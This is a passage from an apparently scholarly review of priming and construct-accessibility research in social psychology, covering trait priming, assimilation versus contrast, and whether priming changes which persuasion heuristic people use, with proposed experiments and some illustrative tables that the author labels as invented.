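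*Category accessibility and social perception* (Srull and Wyer, 1980) reported three experiments with 256 students in total. Again, a longer gap between the priming and the description weakened the effect. But a longer gap between the description and the rating strengthened it, as in the 1977 experiment. So accessibility fades while a person has nothing to interpret, but once they have interpreted something, that interpretation can outlast the prime and gain influence.

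The 1979 design can't separate frequency from recency. A person given 80% hostile sentences has seen more of them, but has also very probably seen one in the last few seconds. Higgins, Bargh and Lombardi separated the two in 1985 by priming competing constructs in the same person, one several times and the other only once, but last. Both constructs fitted the description that followed. After about 15 seconds people tended to use the recent construct, and after two minutes they tended to use the frequent one.

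The synapse model predicts this reversal. It is good evidence that frequency and recency are different sources of accessibility, because the same priming history gave opposite results at the two delays. A general tendency to favour, say, the pleasanter trait could not produce that pattern.

Srull and Wyer could still detect a priming effect after a day, much longer than the two minutes in the 1985 experiment. Their participants had only one primed construct, so even a little remaining activation could make a difference if no other construct had an advantage. In the 1985 experiment, the remaining activation had to outweigh a competing construct. Molden also describes Wentura and Rothermund's distinction between effects that last seconds, which come from the activated content itself, and effects that last minutes or days, which come from changes to what is stored in memory. On this account,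 a day-long effect would have to come from changes in memory.

### Lasting differences between people

Some constructs are accessible without any priming. In *Individual construct accessibility and subjective impressions and recall*, Higgins, King and Mavin (1982) identified such constructs in two studies with 48 undergraduates by asking each student to list the characteristics of various people. In the first study, a trait counted as accessible if the student used it often, and in the second, if the student wrote it down first. A week or two later, the student read an essay about someone whose behaviour reflected some traits that were accessible to the student and some that were not.

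Students left out more of the behaviour that related to their inaccessible traits, both when they gave their impression of the person and when they recalled the essay. After such a long gap, the listing task was probably no longer acting as an ordinary prime. Unlike the trait words used in 1977, chronic accessibility affected which facts people kept as well as how they labelled them.

Nobody assigned the students their accessible traits, which weakens the study. A student who lists "honest" for everyone may do so because honesty matters a great deal to them, and may remember honest acts for the same reason. The study therefore can't separate how easily a trait comes to mind from how important it is to the person.

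In *Accessibility and Applicability*, Higgins and Brendl (1995) combined lasting and temporary accessibility in one experiment, using the construct "conceited". Participants differed in how chronically accessible the construct was to them. The researchers primed it for only some participants, varied the delay, and used behaviour that fitted it to different degrees. Vague behaviour was only weakly related to "conceited", ambiguous behaviour fitted "conceited" and "self-confident" strongly and equally, and contrary behaviour fitted "self-confident" better.

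Even very vague behaviour could make people think of conceit, but only when they were unaware of the prime, the delay was short and the construct's chronic accessibility was fairly high. With contrary behaviour, making "conceited" more accessible had limited influence, because another construct fitted better. The 1977 conclusion therefore needs some qualification, since applicability is a matter of degree and a very accessible construct can make up for a poor fit unless another construct fits well.

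This helps predict when a crossword about professors should affect how the resident reads a signature. The prime could affect how she reads "technical adviser to the water board." It might even affect how she reads the vaguer "friend of the water board" if she also spends her working life among specialists. It probably would not affect how she reads "campaign manager for the pipe company," because a better description of the signer would already come to mind.

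### When people notice the prime

All of these effects are assimilation. By the late 1980s several studies had found that people who could remember the priming words tended to show contrast instead. This was only a correlation, and thinking harder about the stranger might have caused both the contrast and the better memory.

Strack, Schwarz and colleagues (1993), in *Awareness of the influence as a determinant of assimilation versus contrast*, therefore controlled which participants were thinking about the prime. They had 83 students in Germany classify tones as high or low and write down the words that came with them. For some students these words included synonyms for "friendly", and for others synonyms for "dishonourable". Half of the students then spent 40 seconds answering questions about the tone task, such as how many of the words had been adjectives. Everyone then heard about Thomas,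 a research assistant who gives exam questions to a friend in danger of failing, which is both helpful and dishonest. Higher numbers in the table mean more favourable judgements of Thomas.

| Measure | Friendly words, no reminder | Dishonourable words, no reminder | Friendly words, reminder | Dishonourable words, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeability (1–9) | 6.10 | 4.95 | 5.60 | 6.95 |
| Helpful rather than dishonest (1–9) | 6.15 | 4.60 | 5.65 | 6.91 |
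| Tone of the student's own description (1–5) | 2.87 | 1.85 | 2.55 | 2.57 |

Students who got no reminder liked Thomas more after the friendly words, but those who got one liked him more after the dishonourable words. If the questions had only repeated the prime, they should have strengthened the effect seen without the reminder, so the reversal points to awareness.

Strack and colleagues explain it as correction. People who suspect that something irrelevant has affected their view can try to judge again without it. If they have no unaffected impression to go back to, they can shift their answer away from the suspected influence, and they may shift it too far. The third row of the table fits this explanation rather well. In the students' own descriptions, the reminder removed the effect of the words but did not reverse it, so the overcorrection seems to be mostly in the numbers people chose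 and not in how they saw Thomas. I would treat this as tentative, because a five-point score for a single sentence is a coarse measure.

The correction was also larger after the dishonourable words. The reminder raised Thomas's likeability by 2 points after those words, but lowered it by only half a point after the friendly ones. Strack and colleagues suggest that people expect others to be fairly likeable anyway, so they are more likely to suspect that a thought has biased them when it is unkind.

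Contrast can also arise through comparison, without anyone suspecting a bias. Bless and Schwarz (2010), in *Mental Construal and the Emergence of Assimilation and Contrast Effects*, give the example of viewers who rate their own partners as less attractive after watching a television programme with very attractive actors. In their model, people judge a target by forming a picture of it and comparing that picture with a standard. An accessible idea produces assimilation if it becomes part of the picture, and contrast if it becomes part of the standard. Extreme examples tend to become part of the standard, so people judge an imaginary animal to be larger after thinking about extremely small animals.

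The two accounts differ in how far the contrast should spread. Bless and Schwarz point out that a changed standard affects everything a person measures against it, so the actors should make the neighbours look plainer too. Leaving an idea out of the impression of one target should affect only that target. An experimenter could therefore add a second stranger to the Thomas study and see whether the contrast also appears in ratings of that stranger. This test is less conclusive for people who adjust their answers, since someone who still suspects a bias might adjust the second rating as well.

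Correction seems the better explanation of the Thomas results, because they depended on the reminder and a word like "dishonourable" doesn't name a particular person to compare Thomas with. Comparison better explains the results for the actors and the animals. Decoster and Claypool (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Priming Effects on Impression Formation*, analysed assimilation, comparison and correction separately and found a significant average effect for each, so contrast need not have a single explanation.

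Correction does not always lead to contrast. Petty and Wegener (1993), in *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, questioned the assumption that people start with assimilation and then correct for it. Someone who realises that the actors have made their partner look plain would correct their rating of the partner upwards, towards the actors. Higgins and Brendl found that with ambiguous behaviour, greater accessibility could strengthen a judgement even in people who were aware of the priming, if the behaviour fitted the construct well and the construct was chronically accessible enough.

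Ignoring awareness can hide a real effect. Without a record of who got the reminder, the Thomas study would have shown an average likeability of 5.85 after the friendly words and 5.97 after the dishonourable ones, and priming would have seemed to have no effect. Researchers have to measure awareness, or vary it as Strack and colleagues did, because they can't explain a failed experiment just by assuming that half the participants noticed the prime.

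### A new description under the same rule

Suppose a reader always judges strangers by averaging the likability of the traits they seem to have. On the norms from the 1977 experiment, a Donald who is adventurous, self-confident, independent and persistent scores 416 out of 600, while one who is reckless, conceited, aloof and stubborn scores 149. Priming could therefore move the reader's opinion across almost half of the scale by changing which traits the reader averages, without changing the rule.

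The timing of the prime supports this reading. In their 1980 experiments, Srull and Wyer found no effect when they activated the trait after people had read and interpreted the description. If the prime had changed how people turn an impression into a rating, it should still have worked, because they had not yet given the rating. The result isn't decisive, because some people may form their opinion while they read and only report it later. But if the prime mainly affects interpretation, that would explain both this result and the limited effect of accessibility when the behaviour clearly fits another trait better.

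In the town meeting example, these experiments make it plausible that a crossword about professors could lead the resident to take a "technical adviser" for an expert. They give no direct evidence that it would make her judge by expertise instead of by the length of the message. The 1982 results also suggest that, if expertise is chronically accessible to her, she may remember the engineer's title and forget how long the message was. Her vote would then follow the title even if both rules came to mind equally easily, because the title would be the only cue she remembered.

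As with the engineer's title, researchers could detect a change of rule only if everyone described the behaviour in the same way. Participants could read about a version of Donald who is plainly both reckless and persistent, then decide whether to hire him. But even if priming "reckless" made his recklessness count for more, the prime might only have changed the weight of that trait within a rule people were already using, without bringing a different rule to mind.

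## Experiments that prime a rule or a goal

Priming a trait can change how people describe a stranger. To test whether accessibility also changes which rule people use to make a judgement, experimenters have to prime the rule itself or a goal that favours one rule over another. Few experiments have done this, and the one that comes closest to testing the question seems never to have been published in a journal.

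### "Length implies strength"

Chaiken, Axsom, Liberman and Wilson described that research in a 1992 manuscript, *Heuristic Processing of Persuasive Messages*. Their rule was "length implies strength", which would lead the resident to agree with six pages from anybody. In *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985) suggest that people may learn this rule if the compelling messages they have met were usually longer and more detailed than the weak ones.

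People seem to use this rule without any priming. In 1984 Petty and Cacioppo gave students either three or nine arguments for a new compulsory exam. Students whom the exam wouldn't affect agreed more after nine arguments than after three, even when the arguments were weak.

Later works only outline what Chaiken's group did. The manuscript's subtitle, *Chronic and Temporary Sources of Rule Accessibility*, indicates that they studied lasting differences between people as well as priming. Chaiken and Ledgerwood cite it for the claim that a rule has to be both accessible and trusted for people to use it. According to an abstract on Grantome, a database of research grants, making the rule "length implies strength" more accessible led people to use it more when they were uninvolved in the topic. The abstract doesn't name a study, but this manuscript is the most likely source.

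The researchers probably primed the length rule in some people but not others, then gave everyone a message that was, or seemed, long or short and measured their agreement. Length affected agreement more after the prime, at least for uninvolved people who trusted the rule.

If that is right, it supports the rule route better than any of the trait experiments do, mainly because of the condition about trust. If the prime brought the rule to mind, we would expect it to affect only people who trust the rule. A prime that merely drew attention to the page count should also have affected people who think long messages are padded, and might well have turned them against the longer one.

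But the evidence is much weaker than a published experiment would be. Chaiken and Ledgerwood's 2012 chapter still lists the manuscript as unpublished, and neither the chapter nor the grant abstract gives a sample size or an effect size. The wording of the prime also matters, because an exercise that had people read "longer arguments are better arguments" would have told them the rule was true as well as making it accessible. If a summary uses only the word "primed", readers can't tell whether the exercise did both.

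Later researchers also can't repeat the experiment exactly, or tell whether the manuscript contained results that didn't fit. If the grant abstract rests on the same manuscript, the two reports count as one piece of evidence. I take the study as a reason to think the effect is possible, but not as an estimate of its size.

The grant was for testing whether accessibility helps arguments in the same way. Under the proposal, an anti-smoking advertisement might open by reminding viewers of the value "living a long, healthy life" to make its arguments more persuasive. Kruglanski and Thompson describe a related 1997 experiment by Daniel Howard, in which "don't put all your eggs in one basket" was more persuasive than "don't risk everything on a single venture". The familiar phrase had this advantage among people who were uninvolved, distracted or not much inclined to think hard.

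Howard's result could come from accessibility, since people can easily recall the proverb. But a proverb is also easy to read, and some people may take it as accumulated wisdom. Even if accessibility is the explanation, the result would not show that anyone switched rules. It would support Kruglanski and Thompson's view that cues and arguments work alike.

### Goals of accuracy and getting along

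Chen, Shechter and Chaiken (1996) primed goals instead of a rule. In their second study, as Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe it, people expected to discuss with a partner whether broadcasters should announce election returns while the polls are still open. They learned whether the partner was for or against this. Before the discussion, they read a series of fictional scenarios designed to prime either the goal of reaching a valid opinion or the goal of getting along with others. They then read a balanced essay on the issue, listed the thoughts they had while reading, and gave their own opinion.

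People primed to get along gave opinions much closer to their partner's than people primed to be accurate did. Those primed to get along moved in favour of broadcasting when their partner favoured it and against it when their partner opposed it. A good mood or a general willingness to say yes couldn't produce both shifts.

The two groups also listed the same number of thoughts about the issue, so the getting-along prime doesn't seem to have made people lazier. But it did shift their thoughts towards the partner's view, which the accuracy prime did not. When the partner favoured broadcasting, for example, the getting-along group listed more favourable thoughts about the arguments for it and more unfavourable thoughts about the arguments against it.

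This is fairly good evidence for the goal route, but the goal may have influenced the judgement by changing how people read the essay. Perhaps people applied "go along to get along", settled on the partner's view, and then found the essay's arguments for that view more convincing. Or they may have read the essay looking for things they could agree about, and formed their opinion from what they found. In the second case they judged by the arguments, as the accuracy group did, but used a biased selection of them.

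Alternatively, the scenarios may have primed the rule directly. Reading about somebody who keeps the peace by agreeing gives practice in agreeing, so a reader could copy the behaviour without adopting a new goal. As in the dinner-party example, adding a condition in which participants don't know their partner's opinion would distinguish priming the rule from priming the goal, because only people who want to get along should then take a middling position. The essay in this condition would have to be one-sided, because a balanced one would leave most people near the middle anyway.

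An unprimed group would also help. Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe a comparison between two primed groups, so we can't tell whether the stories about getting along made people agree more with their partners or the stories about accuracy made them agree less.

Goals can also change how much people rely on different kinds of information. *Ideals and oughts* reports four studies of persuasion in which the researchers made people's ideals (their hopes and aspirations) or oughts (their duties and obligations) more accessible. Accessible ideals led people to rely more on their feelings about an advertisement, and accessible oughts led them to rely more on the substance of its claims.

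If one input gains influence while the other loses it, the prime has changed the basis of the judgement, much as a change of rule would. But people also changed their view of how informative each input was. The goal may therefore have altered which input they trusted without making the relevant rule come to mind more readily.

A simpler explanation is that the two groups may have been answering different questions, each with the information that suits it. Thinking about hopes may have made people ask "Would I enjoy this?", while thinking about duties may have made them ask "Is this sensible?" *Ideals and oughts* notes that people already tend to rely on feeling more when judging a holiday package than when judging a long-distance phone plan, and more when predicting enjoyment than when predicting cost.

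### When the accessible item is liking

In *The Accessibility of Source Likability as a Determinant of Persuasion* (1992), Roskos-Ewoldsen and Fazio instead raised the accessibility of people's liking for the source of a message. They had people repeatedly express their attitude to the source, which makes an attitude come to mind faster. A likeable source was more persuasive when people's liking was more accessible.

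The repeated ratings made the input to the rule "people I like are right" more accessible but didn't prime the rule itself, so the experiment isn't evidence that priming selects that rule. If the resident always goes along with people she likes, her liking for the engineer can influence her vote only if it comes to mind when she reads his name. Rating him several times beforehand would make that more likely even if her rule stayed the same.

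Of the four routes, this one most resembles answering an easier question, because the ratings gave people a ready answer to "Do I like this person?" An experimenter could test this by asking everyone how much they liked the source just before asking for their opinion of the message, so that everyone's liking was fresh in mind. If the earlier ratings then stopped making a difference, it would mean they had worked by making the liking accessible.

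Kruglanski and Thompson describe a similar finding by Maio and Olson (1998). People who misrepresented their attitude towards a likeable communicator later agreed with the communicator more. Maio and Olson propose that hiding an attitude brings the real one to mind, and that people then use it when they apply the rule about likeable people. Guilt could produce the same result, though. If the resident likes the engineer but has just told someone that she can't stand him, she may try to make up for it by supporting his plan.

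To prime the rule itself, an experimenter would have to make the step from liking to agreement more accessible without changing how much people like someone. That should mainly affect people who accept a premise such as "friends give good advice", and Kruglanski and Thompson point out that not everyone does.

### Practised inferences and strategies

The resident who kept copying the specialist's answer in the quiz was primed by practice. The closest experiment to this on traits is Smith and Branscombe's *Procedurally Mediated Social Inferences* (1987), which compared practice at inferring a trait from behaviour with mere exposure to the trait. It is part of the work, mentioned earlier, that links the longer-lasting effects of trait priming to practice.

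But people practised inferring traits from behaviour, such as "hostile" from a shove. That is still interpretation, so the experiment belongs to the reading route. Calling a shove hostile doesn't require deciding whom to believe or which of two cues to follow.

Galinsky and Moskowitz (2000) primed a more general way of thinking in *Counterfactuals as Behavioral Primes*. People read a story about Jane, a woman who changes seats at a concert shortly before the organisers give away a trip by seat number. In one version she wins because she moved, and in another the prize goes to the seat she has just left. Both endings make readers think about how things might have gone otherwise.

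Afterwards people tried the classic puzzle of fixing a candle to a wall using a box of tacks and some matches. The solution is to empty the box and pin it up as a shelf. More people solved it after a story that invited "what if" thoughts than after one that didn't. In another experiment, people given the same kind of prime were more inclined to look for evidence against a hypothesis about someone's personality.

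The stories have nothing to do with candles, so it is hard to see how they could have worked by making a useful concept accessible. People probably carried over the habit of considering alternatives. The stories didn't simply make them think harder, since Kray, Galinsky and Wong found in 2006 that the same sort of prime made people worse at producing novel ideas. So practice at one mental operation can affect an unrelated task. However, considering alternatives is not a rule for choosing an answer. A resident who considers them might rely on the engineer's title more or less than before.

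In *Adaptive Flexibility and Maladaptive Routines in Selecting Fast and Frugal Decision Strategies*, Bröder and Schiffer (2006) studied rules closer to the judgement heuristics this report covers. Across two experiments, 241 people played a stock market game in which they chose between shares using several pieces of information about each company. One strategy, called "take the best", is to choose by the most reliable piece of information that distinguishes the shares and ignore the rest. The main alternative is to weigh all the information together. The two strategies sometimes lead to different choices, so researchers can tell from a long run of choices which one a person is following.

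At first people tended to adopt whichever strategy paid better in their version of the game. When the researchers then changed the payoffs to favour the other strategy, many people kept using their original one. This is some of the best evidence that past use affects the choice of strategy. The researchers inferred the strategy from cases where the strategies led to different choices, and everyone could see the same clearly labelled information about the companies throughout, so a change in how people interpreted it can't easily explain the pattern.

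The practice that made the old strategy familiar also taught people that it worked, so they may have kept using it for that reason rather than because it was more accessible. Rieskamp and Otto's theory of learning from results also predicts this persistence. Suppose two strategies start with an expectancy of 10 each, and a player then uses one of them successfully 80 times for a payoff of 10 each time. Its expectancy rises to 810 while the other's stays at 10. When the payoffs change, the player would try the other strategy on only about one decision in 82 (10/820). They would take a long time to discover that it had become better, even if both strategies came to mind equally easily.

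An experiment could separate the two explanations by having players use the neglected strategy once, on a practice problem with no payoff, immediately before a real choice. This single recent use should temporarily make the strategy more accessible. Under Rieskamp and Otto's theory, it should make no difference to the choice, because the player earned nothing from it.

### Giving people a rule

Schwarz and colleagues describe an experiment by Winkielman and Schwarz (2001) that changed a rule but kept its cue, the difficulty of remembering one's childhood, the same. The researchers asked some people to recall twelve childhood events, which is hard. They suggested to some participants that unpleasant periods are hard to remember because we avoid thinking about bad things, and to others that pleasant periods are hard to remember because we don't dwell on good things.

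Some participants heard that bad periods are hard to remember, and others heard the same about good periods. Among those who had to recall twelve events, the first group rated their childhoods as less happy than the second did. Both groups had the same hard task, but the first could take the difficulty as a sign of a bad time and the second as a sign of a good one.

This experiment shows more clearly than most that a different rule can turn the same cue into a different judgement, because the two rules pointed in opposite directions and the researchers didn't have to rely on people reinterpreting an ambiguous description. But the researchers supplied the rules, along with a reason to believe them. The experiment therefore shows what happens when people get a new rule or come to trust one more. It doesn't show whether they would also switch between two rules they already held and trusted if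 one became more accessible.

The same difficulty affects research on privacy. In *Unlocking the Privacy Paradox* (2013), Sundar, Kang and colleagues tried to explain why people who say they care about privacy still give away personal information online. They proposed that people decide by heuristics, some of which favour disclosure and some of which discourage it. They primed both kinds, and people were more willing to disclose information after a prime that favoured disclosure.

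The result fits the rule route, but ordinary persuasion could also explain it. Thinking about the benefits of sharing gives people a reason to share, and thinking about who might see their data gives them a reason not to, so the primes could have affected sharing without changing how people decide.

Varying the cue would help show how the first prime works. Some people could see a website that offers a clear benefit, such as a discount, in return for an email address, while others see one that offers nothing. If the prime brought the rule "share when there is something in it for me" to mind, it should increase disclosure mostly on the site that offers a benefit. If it made people feel better about sharing in general, it should increase disclosure on both sites.

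### Dating and happiness

Strack, Martin and Schwarz (1988) surveyed students about their dating and their life satisfaction, and found that the two answers were closely related only when the dating question came first. This is probably the best-known case in which a primed topic appears to dominate a judgement.

But people also treat a questionnaire somewhat like a conversation. If a friend asks "How is your marriage?" and then "How is life?", you will probably talk about work, health or the children, because you have already talked about your marriage. Schwarz, Strack and Mai tested this in 1991 with questions about marriage and life. The two answers correlated at .32 when the life question came first and at .67 when the marriage question came first. When the marriage question came first but an introduction had announced both questions, the correlation was .18.

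The introduction can't have made people's marriages less accessible, since they had just answered a question about them. It seems to have made the two questions sound like parts of one conversation, so people took "life" to mean their life apart from their marriage. In terms of the four routes, it changed how people read the question. Accessibility can still explain the rise from .32 to .67, but an accessible topic evidently doesn't enter a judgement if people think the question excludes it.

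Later studies give reason to doubt the size of the original effect, and perhaps its existence. Schimmack and Oishi (2005) combined the research on question order and found that order had only a small influence on average. The Many Labs 2 project (2018), in which many laboratories repeated 28 published findings, put the relationship questions to more than 7,000 people. The correlation was .38 when the relationship question came first and .44 when the life question did, a slight difference in the opposite direction to the original effect.

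Chance could explain much of the gap between the old and new results. With about fifty people in each version of the 1991 survey, a correlation of .32 is compatible with a true value from about .05 to .55. Some of the later participants may also have thought the two questions belonged together, which would have reduced the effect, but that explanation is hard to rely on unless someone measures how people understood the questions. I don't think the original jump in correlation, from −.12 to .66, should still be used as a typical example of how much priming a topic can affect judgements.

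### A design that would isolate the choice of rule

To show that accessibility determines which rule people use, an experiment should prime one rule, vary that rule's cue separately, and include a competing rule that gives the opposite answer. The resident's two rules suit this design because an experimenter can vary a message's author and length independently.

The prime could be a set of short disputes about a topic such as old furniture. One group identifies the speaker with the relevant training in each dispute and marks that speaker's answer as the one to accept. Another group identifies the speaker who gives the longest statement and marks that answer instead. A third group only corrects the spelling, so it reads the same titles and long statements without practising either inference. No group is told which answers were right, because feedback would teach people that their rule works.

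Each participant then judges one message about the water pipes, which comes from either an engineer or an untrained neighbour and is either one page or six pages long. The six-page version should make the same arguments at greater length, so that it doesn't contain better reasons. The table gives invented average ratings out of 10 for the spelling group, followed by three possible results for the group that practised the expert rule.

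| Message | Spelling group | Expert rule replaces length rule | Expert rule joins length rule | People merely agree more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer, one page | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Neighbour, six pages | 6 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Engineer, six pages | 8 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Neighbour, one page | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The engineer's single page gets a 7 in all three cases, so we couldn't use that message alone to tell them apart. If people have replaced the length rule with the expert rule, support for the neighbour's six pages should fall, while support for the two messages on which the rules agree should not change. If they have added the expert rule to the length rule, support for the neighbour's six pages should not change and support for the engineer's six pages should rise. The group that practised the length rule should show the reverse of whichever pattern appears.

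The experimenter could also give the prime after people have read the message. Srull and Wyer found that a trait prime had no effect then, presumably because people had already interpreted the description. A rule prime might still work, since people use the rule to judge what they have already read. Participants would first read the message to check its layout, which gives them little reason to form an opinion, and write down who wrote it and how long it was. If practice with the furniture disputes then changed their ratings, the cause couldn't be a change in how they read the signature.

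This order would also help with the problem of attention. A primed group may look longer at the author's name because doing so is part of using the rule, so the extra looking isn't necessarily a reason to dismiss the result. In Kruglanski and Thompson's example, someone who believes that only unlit streets in New York are dangerous pays attention to the lighting, while someone who thinks the danger lies between 70th and 90th Street looks at the street numbers. When the prime comes after reading, both cues are already in memory, and any extra attention to one of them must come from how people make the judgement.

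*Accessible content and accessibility experiences* notes that many classic experiments don't separate the effect of what comes to mind from the effect of how easily it comes. The same ambiguity applies to rules. If "experts are right" comes to mind easily, people may take the ease as a sign that the rule is sound, so trust in the rule needs a separate measure. Asking participants about trust several weeks beforehand would identify those who already believed the rule. Asking a random half of them again at the end would show whether the practice had raised their trust.

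Such an experiment would need many more people than most of the studies so far. To test whether a prime changes the influence of a title, researchers would have to compare two differences, which takes about four times as many people as testing one difference of the same size. Three exercises and four messages would make twelve groups, so the 60 students who read about Donald in 1977 would have been enough for five per group.

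## Experiments on time pressure, distraction and motivation

The resident has only five minutes to read the message about the pipes. Time pressure could make her more likely to use a simple rule instead of reading the arguments. The claim about accessibility is that time pressure could also make her more likely to use whichever rule comes to mind first, such as "experts are right" if she has spent the afternoon copying a specialist's quiz answers.

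The claims are easy to confuse because a prime can have a larger effect under time pressure even if only the first claim is true. In an invented example, 100 residents have all evening to read the message, and 40 of them judge it by a rule, 20 using the author's title and 20 using the message's length. With five minutes, 80 use a rule. The table shows the effects the quiz might then have.

| | All evening | Five minutes, more rule use only | Five minutes, primed rule also favoured |
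|---|---|---|---|
| Residents who go by either rule | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| Go by title without the quiz | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Go by title after the quiz | 24 | 48 | 64 |
| Title's share of rule users after the quiz | 60% | 60% | 80% |

In the middle column, the quiz influences eight people instead of four, but only because twice as many people use a rule. The deadline makes people who use a rule more likely to choose the primed one over its competitor only in the last column. An experimenter who finds that priming has a larger effect on rushed people therefore still has to work out which rule they used.

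### How much the topic matters

Much of the evidence that people sometimes rely more on rules comes from experiments that varied their interest in a topic rather than the time they had. In the first experiment of her 1980 article, Chaiken had 207 students read an interview with a university administrator. He either praised undergraduates as responsible and mature or complained that they were the opposite. He then gave two or six arguments for sleeping much less than eight hours a night, or for switching the university to three terms a year. Students expected to discuss either the same topic or a different one at a later session.

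Among students who expected to discuss a different topic, the likeable administrator changed opinions by an average of 2.6 points on a 15-point scale, and the unlikeable one by 1.2. Among those who expected to discuss the administrator's topic, the averages were 2.5 and 1.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The number of arguments had a statistically reliable effect only on the second group.

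The effects of likeability and the number of arguments differed between the two groups, but neither difference was close to significant (p = .25 and .24), so the results don't show that involved students dropped the rule about likeable people and weighed the arguments instead. Chaiken reports this in the article, though Chaiken and Ledgerwood don't mention it in their later summary. On average, involved students moved by only 0.5 points when an unlikeable administrator gave two arguments, and by 2.2 to 3.3 points in the other three conditions, which suggests that either a likeable speaker or six arguments was enough to persuade them.

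Chaiken's second experiment gives stronger support. Eighty students in Toronto read either one argument from a likeable speaker or five from an unlikeable one. The speaker wanted the university to adopt the three-term year, starting either in 1981, when it would affect the students, or in 1985. Students who read about 1985 changed their opinions by an average of 4.7 points for the likeable speaker and 2.2 for the unlikeable one. For 1981 the averages were 2.8 and 3.7. This time the difference between the groups was significant, although the smaller gap for 1981 was not significant alone.

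Five arguments can also serve as a cue for the rule that long messages are strong. The uninvolved students therefore had two conflicting rules, and on average they followed the liking rule. It may have come to mind more easily because they had just read the speaker praising or insulting their university. But an insult may also be a more striking cue than the number of arguments, and the experiment can't separate these two explanations because it didn't include a prime.

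Chaiken and Maheswaran (1994), in *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing*, varied the quality of the arguments instead of their number, making them strong, weak or mixed. People read a favourable description of a new answering machine, supposedly from *Consumer Reports*, a trusted magazine of product tests, or from a pamphlet by the discount chain Kmart. Some people learned that the company had asked only a few respondents, would give their opinions heavy weight and would sell the machine in their area. Others learned that they were part of a large group, that individual opinions mattered little and that the machine would be sold elsewhere.

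When little depended on their opinion, people followed the source and ignored the quality of the arguments. When more depended on it, they followed the arguments if these were strong or weak, even when the source pointed the other way. If the arguments were mixed, the source still influenced them, partly by making their own thoughts about the machine more or less favourable.

This is good evidence that interest changes how much people rely on a rule. But the experiment supplied a cue for only one obvious rule, "credible sources are right", so people had little chance to choose between rules.

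Interest can also make people apply a rule more carefully. Darke and colleagues (1998), in *Accuracy Motivation, Consensus Information, and the Law of Large Numbers*, told students that 80% of their fellow students supported, or opposed, a proposed comprehensive exam in a poll of either 10 or 1,000 students. The students received no arguments about the exam, which would begin either the next year or in ten years.

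Students the exam would not affect tended to follow the majority whatever the size of the poll. Students it would affect followed the majority only when the poll was large. This is reasonable, because a small poll can show a large majority by chance. If students were evenly split, at least eight out of ten in a random poll would still agree about 11% of the time, but an 80% majority in a random poll of 1,000 would be practically impossible.

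The motivated students still used "consensus implies correctness", but they seem to have added a condition to it or checked whether the poll was good evidence of a consensus. So a resident who cares about the pipes might still rely on the engineer's title, but ask whether the engineer trained in water supply or in bridges.

### Whether relevance makes a rule more accessible

Chaiken, Liberman and Eagly proposed in 1989 that caring about a topic might even bring a rule to mind more readily. Kruglanski and Thompson cite a 1988 experiment by Sorrentino and colleagues in support. In that experiment, people high in "certainty orientation", who prefer what is familiar and predictable, were more influenced by a source's expertise when the topic was personally relevant to them. If relevance simply replaced rules with careful reading, expertise should have influenced them less.

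But the result doesn't show why this happened. Relevance may have brought the rule "experts are right" to mind, made people look harder for the author's credentials, or made them less willing to trust their own opinion over an expert's. An experimenter could separate these possibilities by telling everyone the credentials, then measuring how quickly the rule comes to mind and how much people trust it.

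Chaiken's second experiment gives a small hint in the same direction. She asked the students afterwards how far they typically agree with people they like, and expected higher answers from those who thought the change was years away. Their answers were higher after the unlikeable speaker (8.8 against 7.3 on a 15-point scale), but after the likeable one, the students the change would affect gave higher answers (10.3 against 9.0). Relevance may have made them more aware of the rule about liking. It may also have made them think harder about their answers, and Chaiken points out that the question was about people's habits, not the judgement they had just made.

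Kruglanski (2001), in *Motivation and Social Cognition*, gives the example of a person who fears a serious illness and may seek out several experts and study their credentials at length. Despite this high involvement and effort, the person's judgement still depends on "experts are right".

If relevance can both lead people to read more and make rules more accessible, comparing involved with uninvolved people is a poor test of whether accessible rules matter more when people make less effort. The involved group may already have a more accessible rule.

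### Pressure and primed traits

Experiments with trait primes come closer to testing accessibility, because the experimenter decides what is accessible. Many draw on need for closure, which Kruglanski and Webster (1996), in *Motivated closing of the mind*, define as a desire for definite knowledge on an issue. It can be a lasting trait or a response to circumstances. They propose that it makes people reach an answer as soon as possible ("seizing") and then keep it for as long as possible ("freezing").

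If wanting closure makes people seize on the first interpretation that comes to mind, a prime should influence them more when they want closure. Ford and Kruglanski tested this in 1995 with a description that, like the original Donald paragraph, readers could take as adventurous or reckless. Molden and Higgins report in *Motivated Thinking* that people with a high need for closure relied more on the most accessible trait. In one experiment, a second mental task increased the use of the primed trait, while a request to form an accurate impression reduced it. In another, people who scored high on a need-for-closure scale used the primed trait more than low scorers did.

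The second experiment helps rule out the possibility that the extra task merely interfered with reading. People with a high score had no extra task, so they could have taken in as much of the description as anyone else.

In the first study of *Accuracy Motivation Attenuates Covert Priming* (Thompson and colleagues, 1994), a covert trait prime influenced unmotivated people but not people who wanted to be accurate. In two more studies, people became motivated to be accurate only after reading about a stranger. The prime lost its influence only if they recalled what they had read and had the opportunity to think about it carefully.

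In the experiment about Thomas the research assistant, people corrected for a prime when they were reminded of it. Thompson and colleagues found no sign of such correction in their experiment. People motivated to be accurate paid no special attention to the primes and were no more aware of the primes' influence. Instead, they probably considered more of the stranger's behaviour, so a single trait was less likely to determine their impression.

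Contrast seems to need effort too. In 1990 Martin, Seta and Crelia found that people who had to do a distracting task while forming an impression shifted towards the primed concept, whereas undistracted people shifted away from it. They found the same difference between people who shared responsibility for their answers and those who were individually responsible for them, and between people who dislike effortful thinking and those who enjoy it.

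Distraction can increase assimilation for at least two reasons. A distracted person may not think of a second interpretation, or may notice that the prime is irrelevant but be too busy to correct for it. A covert prime should largely rule out the second reason, because people don't correct for an influence they don't suspect. This may also be why careful people in Thompson's first study showed no effect of the prime, while careful people in the 1990 experiments showed contrast.

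Molden and Higgins describe a 1990 experiment by Sanbonmatsu and Fazio in which wanting to be accurate made people rely less on a highly accessible attitude, but not when they were under time pressure. A resident who cares a great deal about the pipes may therefore still go by her feelings about the water board if she is short of time.

All these experiments concern traits or attitudes. They make it likely that pressure strengthens the effect of whatever idea is accessible, but they don't show that pressure would make the resident switch rules.

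### Accessible explanations and norms

In 1993 Donna Webster had participants listen to a student's speech against exchange programmes with foreign universities and judge what the student really thought. People usually infer that a speaker believes what she says, even when they know that someone told her to say it.

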